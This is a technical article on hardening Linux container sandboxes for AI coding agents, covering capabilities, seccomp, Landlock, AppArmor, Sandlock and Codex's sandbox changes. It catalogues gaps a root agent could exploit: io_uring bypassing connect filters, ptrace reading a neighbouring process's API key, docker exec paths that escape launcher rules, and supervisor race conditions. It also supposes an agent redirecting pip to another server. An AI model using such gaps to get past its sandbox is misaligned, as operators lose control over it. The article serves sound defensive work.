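# Restricting Dangerous System Calls in AI Agent Sandboxes: Access-Control Profiles That Bind Root, and Network Filters for Each Sandbox

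## What a container restricts, and what root inside it can still do

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. For agents that write software, the main tool is usually a shell. The model produces a command, a program on the server runs it, and the output goes back to the model. To keep these commands from affecting the whole machine, operators usually run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that is often a Linux container. Inside the container, the commands often run as root, the account with user ID 0, which ordinary file permissions do not stop. The damage an agent can do then depends on which operations the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks for a root process, and with the usual container settings it blocks fewer than the word "container" suggests.

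### System calls and the parts of a container

A program must ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or send a packet, and each such request is a system call. When a shell command writes a line to a file, the shell calls `openat`, then `write`, then `close`. The kernel can refuse any of these calls, and all the protections below add conditions under which it does.

The kernel has no single object that corresponds to a container. *A Practical, Lightweight, and Flexible Confinement Framework in eBPF* (Findlay, 2021) describes a container as just a group of related processes, or even one process, with a shared view of system resources. A container runtime such as Docker assembles that view from several kernel features built at different times for different purposes.

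Namespaces determine what a process in the container can see. Each one gives a group of processes its own version of one kind of resource, such as files, process numbers, users or the network. A process in the container cannot signal a process on the host because the host process has no number in the container's namespace. A separate network stack does not necessarily isolate a container. Docker's security documentation explains that each container has its own stack, but the containers on a host sit on bridge interfaces like machines plugged into one Ethernet switch, and they can talk to each other and to outside hosts if the host's setup permits it. The runtime creates the namespaces when the container starts. Root in an ordinary container lacks the privilege needed to join a different namespace later or to create most kinds of new one.

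Control groups, or cgroups, group processes so that the kernel can track and limit their memory, processor time and disk traffic. The runtime sets these limits from outside the container, and they stop one container from exhausting the host's resources. According to Docker, cgroups play no part in keeping one container from accessing another's data. The kernel can also attach rules about device files and network filters to a cgroup.

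Capabilities restrict root directly. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into separate privileges that an administrator can switch on and off, and a container runtime gives the container's root only some of them. Red Hat lists 14 in Docker's default set. The table shows some of those and some that the set omits, with their meanings from the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*.

| Capability | In Docker's default set | What it permits |
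|---|---|---|
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | yes | Ignoring read, write and execute permissions on files |
| CAP_CHOWN, CAP_FOWNER | yes | Changing the owner of any file; changing the permissions on files that belong to others |
| CAP_SETUID, CAP_SETGID | yes | Switching to any user or group |
| CAP_NET_RAW | yes | Raw and packet sockets |
| CAP_MKNOD | yes | Creating special files, such as device nodes |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | no | Mounting filesystems, creating namespaces, changing device rules and much else |
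| CAP_NET_ADMIN | no | Changing interfaces, routes and firewall rules |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | no | Loading kernel modules |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | no | Tracing any process and reading its memory |
| CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE | no | Setting or clearing the flag that makes a file unchangeable |

Most of the protection comes from the capabilities missing from the table. CAP_SYS_ADMIN alone covers so many operations that *capabilities(7)* calls it "the new root", and a container that holds it has little isolation left. Docker recommends that operators also remove, when starting a container, every capability its processes don't need. Red Hat notes that nobody can modify the capabilities of a running container, and processes inside cannot regain a dropped one even by executing a setuid program (one that runs with its owner's privileges).

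Since Linux 3.8, any process may create a new user namespace, and the creating process holds a complete set of capabilities inside it. According to *user_namespaces(7)*, those capabilities apply only to resources that the new namespace governs, so the process does not regain the privileges that the runtime removed. But they let a formerly unprivileged process call kernel functions that it otherwise could not, such as some kinds of mount. An operator has to block this route separately, for example with a seccomp filter, which refuses system calls by number and by simple argument values.

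File permissions, the oldest of the parts, give each file an owner, a group, and mode bits that set who may read, write and execute it. The owner can change a file's permissions, and the container's root can change them for every file it can see (see the first two rows of the table), so an agent that runs as root can bypass them.

Docker holds that even an intruder with root in a container will find it much harder to do serious damage or reach the host, but concedes that the default capabilities and mounts may not isolate completely. Findlay opens with "Virtualization is not confinement" and argues that containers do a very poor job of containing anything. I don't think they disagree about much, because Docker is mostly concerned with protecting the host, where the missing capabilities help a great deal, while Findlay is mostly concerned with how coarse the rules are. For an agent, the coarse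 rules matter at least as much, because the source code, credentials and network connection it can misuse are typically already inside the container.

### Access control that root must obey

Under discretionary access control, an object's owner can change its permissions at will, as with mode bits. KubeDojo's *Module 4.2*, a training course on Linux security, notes that these checks often cannot distinguish a service's legitimate behaviour from an attacker's when both run under the same user ID. The same problem arises with an agent even when there is no attacker, because its sensible and mistaken commands run under the same user ID.

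Under mandatory access control (MAC), an administrator, not the owner, sets the access rules, and the kernel enforces them on a process whatever its user ID. AppArmor and SELinux are the usual implementations. Root in a properly configured container cannot bypass MAC. KubeDojo says this of root in general, which is too strong, because on most systems root on the host can load and change the rules. Linux has two capabilities for changing or overriding MAC, CAP_MAC_ADMIN and CAP_MAC_OVERRIDE, though *capabilities(7)* mentions only one MAC system, Smack, as implementing them. Docker's default set includes neither capability.

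The kernel calls these systems through Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks. A hook is a point in the kernel's code, just before a sensitive operation, where the kernel calls a function in each registered security module to check whether to proceed. Smalley, Fraser and Vance's *Linux Security Modules* gives the example of `security_inode_permission`, which the kernel calls when a process tries to access a file. The framework has been part of the mainstream kernel since December 2003. It adds no security by itself, because the hooks block nothing without a module that has rules to apply.

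eBPF is a way to put small programs into the running kernel. A privileged process loads the program, and the kernel checks it for safety before letting it run at a hook. Findlay values the fact that administrators can load and unload such programs without restarting the machine, or even updating the kernel, which makes it practical to write a rule for one particular container. For a sandbox that convenience has an obvious other side, since the agent must not be able to do the unloading.

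### Why agents get root, and two ways to avoid giving it

System package managers write to directories that belong to root, set the ownership of the files they install, and often run scripts that create accounts. Services that listen on ports below 1024 need a capability to do so, and many start as root and then switch to another account, which requires CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID. Test suites for server software may do all of this in one run. Many container images also start as root because their author named no other user, and they run that way unless the operator chooses one.

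Docker argues that most containers don't need "real" root because the infrastructure around them already handles remote logins, logs, hardware and network configuration. This holds for a web server whose image someone built in advance, but less well for an agent, whose task may include working out what to install.

One alternative is to refuse root outright. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* says the best way to prevent privilege escalation from within a container is to run its applications as unprivileged users. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox runs AI agents as unprivileged processes* (2026) describes a sandbox built this way, OpenShell. Its policy engine rejects `root` or `0` as the agent's identity, and the agent runs as a user named `sandbox` with no `sudo` command or setuid programs within reach. Seccomp and Landlock, a module that lets a process restrict itself, add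 further restrictions. NVIDIA claims this leaves "no path to privilege escalation" but gives no test results. The reasoning behind the design is still sound, because without CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE the agent is bound by the ordinary permissions on `/etc`, and nobody has to write a policy to enforce them.

Without root, the agent cannot install a system library halfway through a task, so someone has to foresee what it will need and build that into the image. Python packages are easier, because the operator can give the agent's user its own package directory. Refusing root also doesn't restrict what the agent does with its own files and connections. According to KubeDojo, an ordinary non-root process can still reach application secrets, service account tokens, mounted volumes and local network sockets. An agent could delete or leak any of these without root.

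The other alternative is to keep root inside the container but make it an unprivileged user on the host. A user namespace can do this by mapping one range of user IDs onto another. In Docker's example, the host's configuration file contains the line `testuser:231072:65536`, which maps user 0 in the container to user 231072 on the host, user 1 to 231073, and so on up to 296607. None of these host IDs belongs to a real account, so a process that escapes the container has no privileges on the host. The ranges for different users must not overlap, or a process in one namespace could gain access to another.

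Mapped root cannot perform some operations, whatever capabilities it holds. These operations affect the whole machine and belong to no namespace, so the kernel reserves them for processes with privileges in the initial user namespace. *user_namespaces(7)* lists setting the clock, loading a kernel module, creating a device and mounting a filesystem from a block device. Package installation mostly still works, which is the main reason to use mapped root.

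Grattafiori (2016), in *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers*, already counted user namespaces among the basic restrictions on a container, yet Docker ships the feature switched off. The practical costs explain some of that:

- Files on volumes from the host need the right owner in advance, and some storage drivers cannot cope with the mapping.
- The container cannot share the host's network or process namespace, and Docker's `--privileged` option works only if the operator turns the mapping off for that container.
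- Switching the feature on hides the images and containers that already exist on the machine, so Docker advises starting with a fresh installation.
- On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, filesystems need support for ID-mapped mounts, as the notes for the containerd runtime (in Google's copy) point out.

User namespaces have also had their own security holes, and *user_namespaces(7)* describes two. One, fixed in Linux 3.19, let ordinary users gain access to files they previously could not read. The other, fixed in Linux 5.12, let a root process without the necessary capability create a program that carried privileges in the parent namespace.

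For an agent, the more important limitation is that the mapping does not protect the files inside the sandbox. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE still works on any file whose user and group both have a mapping, and the container's own files do, so mapped root can rewrite `/etc` inside the container just as unmapped root can. The mapping is still worth having to protect the host. Refusing root seems simpler when the tasks are predictable; otherwise, mapped root is better than plain root. In either case, the agent still needs rules about which files and addresses it may use.

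### One request, from the call to the refusal

The later sections build on an example in which an agent works on a Python project as root in a container with Docker's default capabilities. The agent should be able to write only to `/workspace` and the directories where Python keeps installed packages. It should be able to connect only to one package mirror, at 10.20.0.5 on port 443.

Now suppose that an installation fails and the agent decides to point pip, Python's package installer, at a different server. The system-wide setting is in `/etc/pip.conf`. The administrator gave that file to root with mode 0444, which lets everyone read it and nobody write to it, the owner included. The agent's process calls `openat` on the file, for writing. The kernel source, in a copy that Google hosts, shows the main checks after the first:

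1. The seccomp filter acts as the call enters the kernel. Docker's default filter disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. Opening files is something that every program does, so `openat` passes, and the filter cannot take account of which file the program wants.
2. The kernel follows the path from `/` through `etc`, checking at each directory that the process may search it. Root may.
3. It checks for conditions that no capability overrides. If the filesystem is read-only, or the file has the immutable flag, or its owner has no mapping in the user namespace, the request ends here. None of these applies.
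4. It compares the request with the mode bits. Mode 0444 does not include writing, so the first answer is a refusal. The kernel then checks whether the process holds CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE over this file. It does, and the refusal becomes permission.
5. It checks the device rules of the cgroup. The file is not a device, so they have no bearing.
6. It calls the LSM hook. The MAC rules for this agent permit writing in `/workspace` and the Python directories only, and the security module refuses. (Some modules decide at a later hook in the same `openat` call, with the same result.)

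The agent gets "Permission denied" even though it is root. Running `chmod` first would not help, because the mode bits affect only step 4.

Step 3 binds root without any MAC rules. An operator could mount the container's whole filesystem read-only and add separate writable mounts for `/workspace` and the package directories. Root would need CAP_SYS_ADMIN to undo that. This is a simple measure for the file half of the example, and I would use it alongside a MAC profile. A read-only mount applies to every process that sees it and restricts only writing, while a MAC profile can also control what a single process may read, which programs it may execute and which capabilities it may use.

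The order above applies to opening a file, and other calls differ. Even root can execute a file only if at least one of its execute bits is set. When a common protective setting is on, the kernel ignores CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE for certain symbolic links in shared temporary directories. A security module, the first to register according to Smalley and colleagues, performs the capability checks, and other modules can also affect the result. A MAC profile that withholds CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE would therefore have stopped the agent at step 4.

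A request must pass every check, whatever their order, so the order matters mainly for reading the logs. According to KubeDojo, a request that the ordinary permissions reject never reaches the MAC rules and so leaves nothing in their audit log. The agent may therefore have attempted a blocked action even if that log is empty.

The default container has no equivalent of step 6 for the network half of the example. The agent can skip the configuration file and give pip another server's address on the command line, without writing anything outside its permitted directories. The seccomp filter allows the resulting `connect` call because network programs need it, and no file permission applies. Root cannot change the firewall without CAP_NET_ADMIN, but the firewall won't block the connection unless someone has written a rule for this sandbox.

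## Listing the dangerous calls and blocking them before the program starts

In the pip example, Docker's seccomp filter had to allow both `openat` and `connect`. Seccomp is more useful against calls that a coding agent hardly ever needs, which an operator can block before the agent's command starts. A Linux process can permanently give up permissions and then start another program, which inherits the restrictions. A launcher, the small program that starts each of the agent's commands, can use two kernel features for this, seccomp and Landlock. Landlock blocks access to files, network ports and some other resources. Both features apply even to root and work without a policy file on the host.

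### Which calls to refuse

The calls below either reach parts of the kernel that builds and tests rarely need or let the agent change something its other restrictions depend on. The fourth column describes Docker's default filter.

| Calls | Harm | An agent's legitimate use | Docker's default filter | Best place to refuse them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting: `mount`, `umount2`, `pivot_root` | Covering or uncovering files, including read-only mounts | Building disk images; nested containers | Refuses them | Withheld CAP_SYS_ADMIN, then seccomp |
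| Namespaces: `unshare`, `setns`, `clone` with namespace flags | Full capabilities inside a new user namespace, and so access to more kernel code | Browser tests; nested sandboxes | Refuses them | Seccomp; Landlock on the newest kernels |
| Other processes: `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev` | Reading another program's secrets or changing what it does | Debuggers | Allows `ptrace` since Linux 4.8, refuses the other two | Landlock, which still permits debugging the agent's own programs |
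| Kernel code: `init_module`, `finit_module`, `bpf` | Running code inside the kernel, beneath the agent's restrictions | Driver development | Refuses them | Withheld capabilities, then seccomp |
| io_uring: `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter`, `io_uring_register` | Kernel flaws that allow container escapes; requests that seccomp cannot check one by one | Some databases and fast input/output libraries | Refuses them | Seccomp |
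| Unusual sockets: `socket` with AF_ALG or AF_VSOCK | A route to rarely used kernel code, or from a virtual machine to its host | Very little | Refuses both families | Seccomp |
| Device control: `ioctl` on device files | Commands to hardware drivers, which contain a great deal of kernel code | Terminals; graphics processors | Leaves `ioctl` open | Cgroup device rules, then Landlock |

Docker notes that many of these calls already require a capability that the container lacks. The filter therefore adds the most protection against actions that require no capability: creating a user namespace, using io_uring, and opening an AF_ALG socket, which reaches the kernel's cryptographic code. Docker blocks AF_ALG because of a flaw, CVE-2026-31431, that let a process gain privileges inside its container.

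Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 6* demonstrates the filter with `unshare`. The command fails with "Operation not permitted" in a standard container and succeeds with the filter switched off. Operators are tempted to switch the filter off when a tool needs a single blocked call. Docker advises against changing the default profile, but if a tool needs an exception, using a copy of the profile that also allows that call removes far less protection than `seccomp=unconfined`.

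The protection listed in the `ptrace` row is weaker than it looks. Docker withholds CAP_SYS_PTRACE to stop a container from tracing arbitrary processes. But a process doesn't need that capability to trace another one that has the same user ID and no extra privileges, unless the host limits tracing to a program's own children, as some distributions do. If everything in the container runs as root, the agent may therefore be able to read the memory of the other processes there. One of them could be the program that sends requests to the model and holds the API key, which is a good reason to run that program outside the container.

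Raw and packet sockets also remain available, because Docker's default capability set includes CAP_NET_RAW. An agent that installs packages and runs tests has little use for them, and dropping the capability blocks their creation.

### What a seccomp filter can check

A seccomp filter takes effect in this order:

1. The launcher sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops setuid programs from raising their privileges, and gives the kernel a filter. The filter is a short program that can do little more than compare numbers.
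2. The launcher starts the agent's command. The command and all its children inherit the filter, and no system call removes it, even for root.
3. At each system call, the kernel runs the filter first. It supplies the call's number, the processor type, and up to six argument values exactly as the program passed them.
4. The filter returns a verdict: carry on, fail with an error, kill the process, or ask a supervisor. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest verdict.

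Some rules need only the raw argument values. `socket` takes the socket family as a number, so the filter can refuse AF_ALG and allow ordinary internet sockets. But `connect` takes a pointer to the memory where the program has stored the destination. The filter cannot read that memory, so it cannot distinguish the package mirror at 10.20.0.5 from any other server. With `openat`, the filter can check whether the program is opening a file for writing, but not which file. With `ioctl`, it can refuse a particular command number but cannot check which device the command is for.

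The same limit applies to filtering the creation of namespaces. The older `clone` call receives its flags as a number, and Docker's filter refuses the flags that create namespaces. The newer `clone3` receives a pointer to a structure that holds the flags, which the filter can't read. According to *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock*, a proposal to the kernel's developers, container runtimes have therefore had to block `clone3` entirely.

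A filter can also miss a second route to the same function. On some older processor types, programs can reach the socket functions through a combined call named `socketcall`, which Docker blocks so that programs can't use it to bypass the check on socket families. Docker's filter is an allowlist, so calls added by future kernels stay blocked until someone permits them, whereas a list of forbidden calls lets through any call its author forgot or couldn't have known about.

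### Why io_uring needs its own rule

io_uring is an interface for carrying out many file and network operations quickly. The program and the kernel share a queue in memory. The program writes requests into it, such as opening a file or connecting to an address, and the kernel carries them out and writes back the results. One system call can submit a whole batch, and in one mode the kernel picks up new requests without any call at all. If a filter refuses `connect`, it never runs on a connection that the program requests through the queue.

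Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a gap of this kind. A fix dated 6 February 2026 in the change history of *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the component that confines Codex's commands on Linux, added the three io_uring calls to the filter for commands without network access. Anyone writing a similar filter should start by listing the ways a program can reach the network, because `connect` is only the most familiar one.

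Linux 7.0, released in April 2026, has a new mechanism for filtering io_uring operations (LWN, 2026). In time, this may let runtimes allow io_uring for files and refuse it for connections. For an agent, blocking the three calls is still simpler, and software that can use io_uring usually falls back to ordinary calls when it is missing. Security modules generally have less trouble with io_uring because their hooks are in the kernel functions that open files and connections, and requests from the queue also go through those functions.

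### Letting a supervisor decide

Seccomp can pass the decision about a call to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The kernel suspends the program mid-call and notifies the supervisor, which can read the program's memory to find the address or path behind a pointer. The supervisor then tells the kernel to fail the call or let it continue.

Telling the kernel to continue the call is dangerous because the kernel reads the program's memory again instead of using the copy that the supervisor read. By then, another thread of the same program may have replaced a permitted address with a forbidden one. Tal Garfinkel catalogued hazards of this type in 2003, in a paper about sandboxes that intercept system calls.

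*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox for agents built with this problem in mind. When a program tries to connect, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, duplicates the program's socket and uses the copy to make the connection itself. The original call never continues, so later changes to the program's memory have no effect. The supervisor cannot make the `execve` call, which starts a new program, on the program's behalf. Instead, it freezes every thread and process that could alter the arguments, reads them, and lets the call continue. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call. For rules about file paths, Sandlock avoids the problem by leaving the decision to Landlock.

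### Landlock

Landlock is a security module, so the kernel calls it after working out which file a path leads to, and pointers in the system call's arguments don't prevent it from checking that file. An administrator loads AppArmor's profiles, but Landlock's rules come from the process that is about to be restricted.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation, describes the procedure. The launcher creates a ruleset and declares which kinds of action it governs, such as writing to files or connecting over TCP. It adds rules that permit some of those actions for particular directories or ports, applies the ruleset to itself, and starts the agent's command. From then on, the kernel refuses every declared action that no rule permits. Undeclared actions remain unrestricted, except moving files between directories, so a forgotten declaration leaves a gap without producing an error.

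For the Python project, the launcher could declare all the file and network actions that the kernel supports and add these rules:

- Read and execute in `/usr`, `/lib`, `/bin` and `/etc`.
- Read, write, execute, create and delete in `/workspace` and the Python package directories.
- Read and write `/dev/null`, which many build tools need.
- Connect over TCP to port 443.

The agent can no longer open `/etc/pip.conf` for writing, even though it is root and the container has no other MAC rules. Compilers and pip also need a temporary directory, and the operator can point them to one inside `/workspace`.

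Landlock's restrictions apply even to root, and every child process inherits them. A restricted process cannot remove them, but it can add another ruleset as a new layer, and an action then needs permission from every layer. The kernel allows at most 16 layers. Landlock can only deny actions that other checks would allow, so a wrong rule can break the agent's work but cannot give it new permissions.

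It also allows a restricted process to trace only processes under at least the same restrictions, which closes most of the `ptrace` gap in Docker's default. The agent can debug its own test run but cannot read the memory of an unrestricted program running beside it.

The launcher can get some details wrong:

- Files that it opened before applying the ruleset stay usable afterwards, so it should close whatever the agent does not need.
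- Before Linux 7.0, a ruleset restricted only the thread that applied it and that thread's later children. A launcher with several threads could leave some of them free.
- Docker usually builds a container's files from stacked layers with a filesystem called OverlayFS. Landlock treats each layer and the combined result as separate sets of files, so the rules must name the combined paths that the agent uses.

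### Which rules current kernels support

Landlock has gained features quickly, so the rules available depend on the kernel. Programs can query the kernel for the version number in the first column.

| Landlock version | Linux release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | `ioctl` commands to devices |
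| 6 | 6.12 | Signals, and abstract UNIX sockets (local connections without a file name) |
| 7 | 6.15 | An audit log of refused requests |
| 8 | 7.0 | Restricting all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | UNIX sockets that have a file name |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same step |
| 12 | 7.4, probably | Capabilities and namespaces |

An agent under the signal rule can signal only processes inside the same restrictions, with no exceptions. Salaün (2026) submitted the rule for named UNIX sockets in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*. This rule matters if the operator has put Docker's control socket inside the container, because any program that can connect to that socket can send commands to Docker. UDP rules did not arrive until June, as Salaün (2026) explained in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*. On an older kernel, a launcher that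 permits only TCP port 443 still lets the agent send UDP traffic anywhere.

In every version up to 12, network rules can specify ports but not addresses, so the rule for port 443 allows connections to the mirror and to every other server that listens on that port.

Version 12 would help restrict several of the calls in the table of dangerous calls. It lets a launcher list the capabilities that a process may use and the types of namespace it may create or join. Salaün recommends setting both limits, because a process gains full capabilities in a new user namespace. If a launcher withheld CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, root in the sandbox would have to obey ordinary file permissions again. The process would still appear to hold the capability, but attempts to use it would fail. These rules are missing from the changes that Salaün (2026) listed in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*. They probably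 belong to 7.4, which the source repository of the Linux kernel (2026) lists only as a release candidate, so most servers will not have them yet.

Salaün advises developers to apply whatever rules an older kernel supports and to carry on if it supports none. This makes sense for a program such as a document viewer, which runs on thousands of different machines and benefits from even partial protection against its own bugs. It is the wrong default for an agent's launcher, because the agent could run without the intended restrictions and the operator might not notice. Sandlock requires version 6 and won't start on anything older.

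Operators can't tell from a version number whether a kernel has the latest fixes. In July 2026, Linux kernel developers fixed an omission in Landlock's TCP rule that had let some connections bypass it since the rule was introduced. The same month, the 6.18 series received a fix for a gap in the signal rule. The TCP omission lasted for years even though Landlock had only 2,571 lines in Salaün's August count and its tests exercise 91.6% of them. Operators should install kernel updates promptly and test the rules they depend on.

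### Sandlock's split between the kernel and a supervisor

Sandlock combines these tools by deciding each question at the earliest point where the answer is reliable. When the answer is available before the program starts, Sandlock compiles the rule into Landlock or seccomp, and the kernel alone enforces it. These rules cover directories, TCP ports and calls that are never acceptable. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on details available only when a call is made, such as the destination of a connection when the rules name particular hosts, or the arguments of a new program. Sandlock refuses if neither the kernel rules nor the supervisor can decide without a race condition.

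For the package mirror, Landlock can enforce a rule that allows TCP port 443, but it cannot filter by IP address, so the supervisor enforces the rule that allows only 10.20.0.5 on port 443.

Wang and Zheng assume that the sandboxed program may run an attacker's code or read an attacker's data, including package scripts, downloaded files and commands the model generates. They trust the kernel, the supervisor and the program that runs the agent. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws, side channels, attackers who already have privileges on the machine and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. They write that a small virtual machine "remains the right answer" for hostile workloads from several customers on one machine.

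The design is intended for a developer's own computer, where the sandbox runs without root privileges. Someone who applies it to an agent running as root in a container has to keep the supervisor out of the agent's reach, most simply by running the supervisor outside the container.

Agents also move between stages that need different permissions. Installing packages requires access to the mirror and write access to the package directories, but the tests that follow usually require neither. Sandlock lets the host program register a function that runs when the agent starts a new program. The function can then withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against treating the program's name as a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own. The name is useful only for deciding when to tighten rules that the kernel and the supervisor enforce.

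The speed measurements come from a modest machine with a Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long from start to finish. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Redis, a database that serves many small requests, handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. For reads, the figures were 74,200 and 73,900, so any difference is within the noise. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate.

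The Redis result, however, is weak evidence of the supervisor's overhead, because the test used Sandlock's default static rules and the kernel did nearly all the enforcement once the server was running. In a separate test, where the supervisor handled every message between two small programs, the typical round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, compared with 19 for Docker. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible for an agent that downloads packages or waits seconds for a model's reply, but it could add up for a test suite that exchanges millions of small messages with a local database.

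The evidence that Sandlock confines anything is more limited. Wang and Zheng, who developed the tool, ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted directories or connect to a host not on the list, and all ten gave the result the policy required. The checks tested normal operation and did not include attempts to break the tool. Wang and Zheng also report that Python, make, Node.js and pytest ran without changes once each had access to its temporary directories.

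Sandlock also cannot use cgroups, because it runs without root. Its supervisor instead counts the memory that a program requests, and Wang and Zheng concede that cgroups are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust memory. Sandlock's seccomp filter lists forbidden calls, whereas Docker's lists allowed ones, so calls that future kernels add will get past Sandlock's filter unless someone adds them to the list. An operator who runs Sandlock inside a Docker container would have Docker's cgroup limits and allowlist in addition to Sandlock's rules.

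### How Codex changed its sandbox in 2026

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used this combination on Linux in December 2025, restricting files with Landlock and blocking the network with seccomp. Commands could write only to directories the user had approved and had no outgoing network access by default.

OpenAI has since moved most of the file restrictions to bubblewrap, a tool that builds a sandbox from namespaces and mounts. It added bubblewrap behind an experimental switch in early February 2026, then made it the default in version 0.115.0. By late April, Codex looked for a copy of bubblewrap on the user's system first and, if it found none, used a bundled copy and showed a warning. Landlock remains as a fallback that the user can select. Codex still sets `no_new_privs` and applies a seccomp network filter inside the bubblewrap sandbox.

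The fallback rules show one reason for the change. Codex uses Landlock only if the older policy model can express the user's file policy. Otherwise, it stays with bubblewrap so that read-only or forbidden folders inside a permitted folder stay protected. Landlock handles such exceptions poorly because, within one ruleset, a rule that permits writing in `/workspace` covers everything below it, and no other rule can exclude `/workspace/.git`. Mounts make the exception easy, since the sandbox can mount `/workspace` writable and then mount `/workspace/.git` read-only on top.

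Bubblewrap must be able to create user namespaces. The first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 1) doesn't support them, and Codex now reports this clearly instead of failing later with an obscure error. Docker's default filter also blocks them. A team that runs Codex inside an ordinary Docker container must therefore choose between loosening Docker's filter, selecting the Landlock fallback, and relying on the container alone. The fallback looks like the best option if the file policy is simple. Loosening the filter gives the agent access to the kernel code that the filter was meant to block.

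Codex offers three network settings, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026): no network access, traffic only through a supervised proxy, or no restriction. NVIDIA's OpenShell uses Landlock and seccomp, as Codex did in 2025.

### What both mechanisms leave open

Neither seccomp nor Landlock can limit the agent to one server, so the Python example still needs a supervisor, a proxy or a network filter to restrict its network access.

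Current versions of Landlock also cannot control `chmod`, `chown` or the setting of extended attributes. A root agent that cannot write to `/etc/pip.conf` can still change the file's owner or remove everyone else's permission to read it. Seccomp could block `chmod` altogether, but package installers and archive tools need it. The read-only mount from the previous section does stop these changes, so it is worth keeping even when Landlock protects the file's contents.

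A launcher's restrictions apply only to the processes it starts and their descendants. Many agent systems run each command with `docker exec`, which starts a new process in an existing container. That process does not descend from an earlier launcher, so it inherits no Landlock rules from it. Docker applies its seccomp filter to these commands, but the operator must also run each one through the launcher. If the operator overlooks a path, such as a debugging tool or a second way of running shell commands, the agent gets a root process without the launcher's restrictions.

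The rules also cannot separate harmful actions from harmless ones among those they permit. The agent can delete the project in `/workspace`, or put altered code into the Python package directories. If a program outside the sandbox later imports that code, the code runs with the program's permissions. The tools that manage the agent should therefore have their own Python installation, which the agent cannot write to.

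Landlock also can't relax restrictions on a running process, only add them, so an agent that turns out to need another directory has to restart under a new ruleset. *[RFC] Landlock*, a proposal that kernel developers are discussing, would give Landlock changeable rules and its own supervisor.

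## Writing and attaching a profile that root must obey

A Landlock ruleset covers only the processes that a launcher starts. AppArmor, the MAC module that Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE use by default, is set up from outside the container. An administrator writes a profile, loads it into the host's kernel and tells the container runtime to attach it. Every process in the container then runs under the profile, including those started later with `docker exec`. Root inside the container can't change the rules because it lacks the required capability.

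If the operator doesn't specify a profile, Docker attaches `docker-default`. According to Datadog's *Container security fundamentals part 5* (2023), Docker designed this profile to offer some protection without risking compatibility. It blocks mounting filesystems and writing to sensitive files under `/proc`, but it does not restrict ordinary files, so it would not stop the agent from rewriting `/etc/pip.conf`. A custom profile replaces `docker-default`, so it must include the same restrictions.

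### A profile for the Python project

The profile below assumes that `/bin` and `/lib` in the image are links into `/usr`, as on current Debian, and that the operator mounts `/workspace` from a developer's directory on the host. It is a starting point, and a trial run will probably reveal a few missing lines.

```
abi <abi/4.0>,
include <tunables/global>

profile agent-python {
  include <abstractions/base>

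  / r,
  /etc/{,**} r,
  /usr/{,**} mrix,
  /workspace/{,**} mrwklix,
  /usr/local/lib/python3.*/site-packages/{,**} mrwklix,
  /proc/[0-9]*/** r,
  /proc/{cpuinfo,meminfo,stat} r,

  capability chown dac_override fowner,

  audit deny mount,
  ptrace peer=agent-python,
  signal (receive) peer=runc,

  network inet stream,
}
```

**Opening lines.** The `abi` line names the set of kernel features the rules were written for. The `include` lines bring in shared definitions and the rules that nearly every program needs, such as those for reading system libraries and using `/dev/null`. Older profiles use `#include`, which is not a comment despite the `#`. valoq (2025), in *Upstream kernel socket path isolation*, reports losing a few hours to this. In the same exchange, John Johansen, AppArmor's maintainer, agrees that the base rules are "problematic" because they allow local sockets.

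**File rules.** In these rules, `r` permits reading, `w` writing, `k` locking, `l` creating hard links, `m` loading a file as executable code, and `ix` running a program under the same profile. The pattern `{,**}` covers a directory and everything below it. The profile is an allowlist, so the kernel refuses writes to `/etc`, which no rule permits. AppArmor also treats `chmod` and `chown` as writing, whereas Landlock doesn't restrict them.

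The profile has no rule for `/root` or `/run/secrets`, so the agent cannot read credentials stored there. It can still find out that the files exist and see their metadata. Johansen concedes this and says the kernel does not let a security module hide files completely.

Hard links need special treatment in a path-based system, because a hard link gives an existing file a second path. According to AppArmor's manual, a new link must have no more permissions than the original file. A link in `/workspace` to `/etc/pip.conf` would turn read permission into write permission, so the kernel refuses to create it.

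**Capabilities.** The developer's files belong to another user ID, so the container's root needs `dac_override` to write to them. The profile's file rules still apply when root uses that capability. The profile denies the other 11 in Docker's default set, including the one for raw sockets, and it cannot restore any that Docker removed. According to AppArmor's manual, some capabilities make the confinement only "advisory", such as those that let a process load kernel modules.

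An agent that also installs system packages would need more capabilities, as well as write access to most of `/usr` and parts of `/etc`. A profile that allows all this protects little inside the container, so operators should build system packages into the image where they can.

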